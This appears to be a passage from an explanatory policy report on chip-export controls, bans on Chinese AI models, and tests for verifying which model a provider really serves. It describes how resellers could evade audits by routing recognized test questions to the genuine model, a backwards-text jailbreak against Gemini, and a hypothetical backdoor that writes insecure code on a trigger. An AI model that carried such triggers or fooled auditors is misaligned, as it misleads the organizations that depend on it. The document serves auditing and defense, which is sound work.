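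The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections could let an owner move chips before the inspector arrived. Surprise visits would avoid this, but the text doesn't appear to require them.

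Congress hasn't yet enacted the bill. It is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers are considering adding to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill by mid-October. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on December 3 Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip restrictions for the first time. His support improves the restrictions' chances, though negotiators could still weaken or drop them.

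### Privacy and the cost to small providers

The burden on customers depends mostly on the threshold. Someone who spends tens of millions of dollars on computing has already given a bank most of the details that Egan and Heim want. The 2024 proposal had no threshold for its identity checks. A small company that rents out web servers might have 20,000 foreign customers, and at $10 a check it would spend $200,000 to verify people who mostly run blogs and online shops. It would also have to work out which of its customers were foreign, the same problem Anthropic faced in June.

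BSA, a software industry group, asked the Commerce Department to change the proposal, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024). The November rule avoids most of this burden because it covers only large amounts of computing power supplied to particular companies, but it can still be hard on smaller AI data centers. If lawyers and ownership research cost $500,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a provider earning $5 million and 0.05% for one earning $1 billion. The small provider might turn away all customers with complicated ownership, including honest ones.

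Developers have their own reason to worry about privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips and also build AI models, so a startup that explains a large order may be telling a competitor its plans. Thieves would also target the personal details of directors and owners, as they do ID photos. Still, customer checks would affect far fewer people than making every chatbot user show a passport, and the provider wouldn't need to read anyone's data.

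AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or canceled after the November rule. The rule was meant to stop some of that business. Other orders may return once providers have licenses or clearer guidance, and the total doesn't show how many orders came from Chinese labs training advanced models.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train their models at home and run them overseas. If so, the rule would make training harder by leaving them fewer advanced chips. It would do less to stop them from running finished models abroad, because they can spread that work over many small rentals. A lower limit would catch more of those rentals but would also require ownership checks on many more ordinary customers.

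## Approved-model lists and tests of which model is answering

Companies and governments choose which AI models they will use, usually by name. A company might approve a dozen models and set its software to refuse requests for any other. Governments have more often listed the models they prohibit. Texas and Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. To enforce these bans, officials would have to know which model a product actually uses.

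### What the bans cover

The device bans were mainly meant to protect data. CyberScoop quotes an earlier House report that called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". The app sends what users type to DeepSeek, so blocking it on an employee's phone removes that risk.

But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a company can run them on its own servers without sending DeepSeek anything. The November report is about this kind of use. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accept that US hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, but they still worry about dependence on Chinese developers and about how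 the models behave. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the companies had broken a law.

DoorDash used its own approval process to approve 25 Chinese model families that it then deployed, each costing at least $5,000 to run, so Chinese origin alone evidently didn't rule a model out. DoorDash told the committees it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The time a company would need to comply with a ban would therefore depend heavily on how it had used the model.

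*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise US companies' costs. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the committees partly agree about cost. They found that US developers had not yet matched the combination of price, performance and flexibility that draws companies to Chinese models.

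### Same name, different model

Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Before then, a federal contractor who used Composer 2 could have declared in good faith that it used no Chinese AI. Anysphere has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models.

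The name on an approved list can fail to settle what runs in several other ways.

| What happens | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| A company fine-tunes a model and renames it | Most of what the model learned | Name, skills, refusals |
| A developer updates a model without renaming it | Name | Any of its behavior |
| A host compresses the weights | Name, most benchmark scores | Some answers |
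| A reseller substitutes a cheaper model | Name, price | The whole model |
| A host adds hidden instructions | Name, weights | Tone, format, refusals |

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the model needs, so a host can serve more customers with the same chips. A developer might also, without deceiving anyone, point a model name ending in "latest" to a new version every few months, so a company that approved the model in March may be using a different one by June.

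The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. This would help buyers whose suppliers are honest, but it only declares the models' identity unless somebody checks it. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes one way to check a model's ancestry when the weights are available. The method gives the model a set of prompts and records which words it favors at several stages of its internal calculation. Related models should produce similar lists. An outsider couldn't do this with Composer 2 unless Anysphere supplied the weights.

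### Asking the model what it is

A customer who can only send prompts might start by asking the model its name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. The researchers also gave three other companies' models a hidden instruction to call themselves Meta's LLaMA, and the models mostly complied.

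Benchmarks aren't much better at revealing compression. On a broad test of knowledge, a large Llama 3 model scored 78.2% before compression and 77.8% after. Comparing the exact text of answers also failed. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling, sent 100 questions to several providers, and found that the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the same model. Differences in hardware and software can change a word, which can then change every word after it.

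### Comparing many answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test that allows for this variation. An auditor chooses 25 prompts that each ask the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia. The auditor sends each prompt about ten times to a trusted copy of the model and about ten times to the provider being tested, collecting 250 answers from each.

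The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token, meaning a word or piece of a word. In simplified form,

distance = average matches between two trusted answers + average matches between two provider answers − 2 × average matches between one of each

In an invented example, two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two of the provider's answers match at 14, and a trusted answer matches a provider's answer at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the provider were running the same model, all three averages would be close to 12 and the distance would be near zero.

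The distance would rarely be zero, even for an honest provider, because the answers are partly random. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the auditor can shuffle the 500 answers into two new groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the claim that the provider is serving the trusted model. This test would wrongly reject an honest provider's claim about 5% of the time.

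At that false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (altered so that their text is later recognizable). It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. It caught every swap between unrelated models, but it caught some swaps between two Llama models only about three quarters of the time.

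Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, so the test was unlikely to flag any services if all were honest, but it flagged 11. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does.

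These failures don't prove fraud, since a host may have compressed the weights to save money or made a mistake in the settings. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers, so most customers had no way to know. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this and say they didn't share the results with any companies before publication.

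An auditor who has a copy of the weights can run a more sensitive test. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor gets one answer from the provider and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks them all by their probability under the trusted model. If the two models are the same, the provider's answer should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, a compressed model's answers would tend to cluster in one part of it. Outsiders can't use this method on a closed model because they don't have its weights.

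### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Newer tests use much shorter answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model picks certain numbers far more often than others, and those numbers differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used such differences to fingerprint 165 models from their choices of numbers, colors, animals and similar items in four languages, at a total cost of about $34.

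Bruckner set the threshold so that the test rejected genuine matches and accepted impostors at the same rate. That rate was 7.3% with the full set of questions and 10.6% with about 120 one-word questions.

In another possible case like Composer 2, the fingerprint of a service sold as a company's own flagship model was indistinguishable from that of an open-weight Qwen model. But the method assigned models to the right family only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. A government could use it to decide which suppliers to question, but it is far too unreliable for deciding which ones to bar from contracts.

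In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each audit consists of five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times, and costs less than five cents. For the four models they studied in most detail, the audits were correct more than 99.5% of the time.

That average is weak evidence about false alarms because, for each model, 15 of the 16 cases were substitutes and only one was genuine. On this mix, a test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged 5% of genuine services would still be right 99.7% of the time.

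Harmless settings caused many more false alarms. When Miao and colleagues told a DeepSeek model to answer in a standard data format, the test rejected it at least 99% of the time, although the model hadn't changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed up to 31% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral instruction or a lower limit on answer length. A company that finds a mismatch should therefore ask the host about its settings before accusing anyone of substitution.

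### Testing the resellers

Resellers have an incentive to substitute models because they can charge for an expensive one and supply a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resale services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested three popular ones that claimed to offer eight models each.

Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a fingerprint test. At two of the resellers, a service advertised as GPT-5 matched GLM-4, a small open model, and at the third, one advertised as GPT-4o-mini matched a small Qwen model. Four of the mismatches are harder to explain as cheating, because the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These may be errors in the test, or the reseller may have moved customers off an old version.

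Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on six services they had set up themselves, three of which served the model they claimed to serve. They also ran the test by Gao and colleagues.

| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model equality test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

With those fingerprint error rates, the share of flags that are correct would depend on how common substitution is in the market being tested. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 resold services and 450 of them are substituting. The test would flag about 428 of those and 17 honest ones, so 96% of the flags would be correct. If the auditor tested 1,000 reputable hosts and only 20 were substituting, the test would flag about 19 of those and 29 honest ones, so most of the flags would be wrong.

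A reseller can also make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the model equality test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. Mixing in an entirely different model is easier to detect. In simulations by Miao and colleagues where a reseller replaced half of the answers at random, 250 requests were enough to estimate the replaced share to within about six percentage points.

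Real resellers might choose which requests to substitute. If they recognize a well-known test question, they can send it to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Bruckner's answer is to reword everyday questions for each audit so that there is no fixed list to recognize. A hundred requests for random numbers from one account would still look odd, but the auditor could spread them over several accounts, as distillation campaigns do to avoid notice.

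### Signed weights and attested hardware

A company that runs a model on its own servers can easily check the model's identity. The developer publishes a signed cryptographic hash of the weights, and the company computes the hash of its downloaded copy and compares the two. At two gigabytes per second, hashing a 1,000-gigabyte model takes about eight minutes. Any change to the weights, including compression, produces a different hash.

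This strictness is a problem for companies that customize models. After Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen, its version no longer matches the hash that Alibaba published. Airbnb could sign a statement naming the original model, but as with signed web requests, the signature would show only who made the statement, and others would have to trust that it was true.

Someone who uses a model through another company's service never receives the model file, so they can't compute its hash. Hardware attestation can do this for them. The host runs the model in a protected area of the chip, which the host's other software can't alter. The hardware measures the software and weights loaded there, signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it to the customer. The customer compares the measurements with the published values before sending any prompts. A host that had swapped in a smaller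 model would fail this check even if it could recognize test questions.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost for a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100.

| | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before first word, one request at a time | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Delay before first word, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Output, one request at a time | 117 tokens per second | 99 | 15% less |
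| Output, 64 requests at once | 971 tokens per second | 943 | 3% less |

The last row is the most relevant to a busy host. A company with 1,000 such chips would need about 30 more to produce the same output. The researchers didn't test large models that run on many chips at once, and the overhead could be different for those.

Getting hosts to cooperate may be harder than paying for the chips. The host has to offer attestation, the developer has to publish the expected hashes, and outsiders have to be able to inspect the software that runs the model. Customers also have to trust the chip manufacturer. A host that secretly compresses the model to save money has a strong reason not to offer attestation, but a large customer such as a government could refuse to buy without it.

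Alternatively, the host can produce a mathematical proof that it ran a particular model on a particular input, which anyone can check without trusting the hardware. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which one such proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model, which was far too slow for a chatbot.

### The right model can still be unsafe

Even perfect attestation would establish only which model is answering, not how safely it answers. Zhang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored how harmful its answers were. With a jailbreak that writes the request backwards, Google's official service scored 0.90 out of 1 and the three resold versions about 0.67, so a customer who insisted on the genuine model would have got more harmful answers.

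All three resold versions matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the fingerprint test, but they answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for the official service. The cause is unknown. The resellers may have changed settings that affected long medical questions more than the fingerprint questions, or the fingerprint may have been wrong. A hospital that checked only the fingerprint would have approved a service that answered most of the exam questions incorrectly.

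Before adding a model to its approved list, an organization therefore needs to test how the model behaves in the setup it will actually use. For a customer service assistant, it could check whether the model reveals one guest's address to another. A coding agent with access to a power company's network needs much tougher tests, including attempts to trick it into running an attacker's commands. The approval should name the exact version and settings that passed. The committees write that someone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars, so a test result for the original wouldn't apply to every model built from it.

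The best argument for also considering a model's origin is that tests can miss rare behavior. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model to write insecure code when a prompt mentions a particular agency, and one prompt in a million mentions it. An evaluator who tries 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China also found that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, it matters who trained the model and which government could have pressured them.

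This argument justifies more caution for a power grid than for a restaurant's delivery estimates, and the committees' proposed ban is limited to federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. American models can't be assumed safe either, since an American developer could also make a mistake or employ someone who tampers with the training data. The committees also recommend systematically evaluating Chinese models. An agency could evaluate every model on its list the same way, and run a cheap fingerprint test each week to detect when one has changed and needs to be evaluated again.
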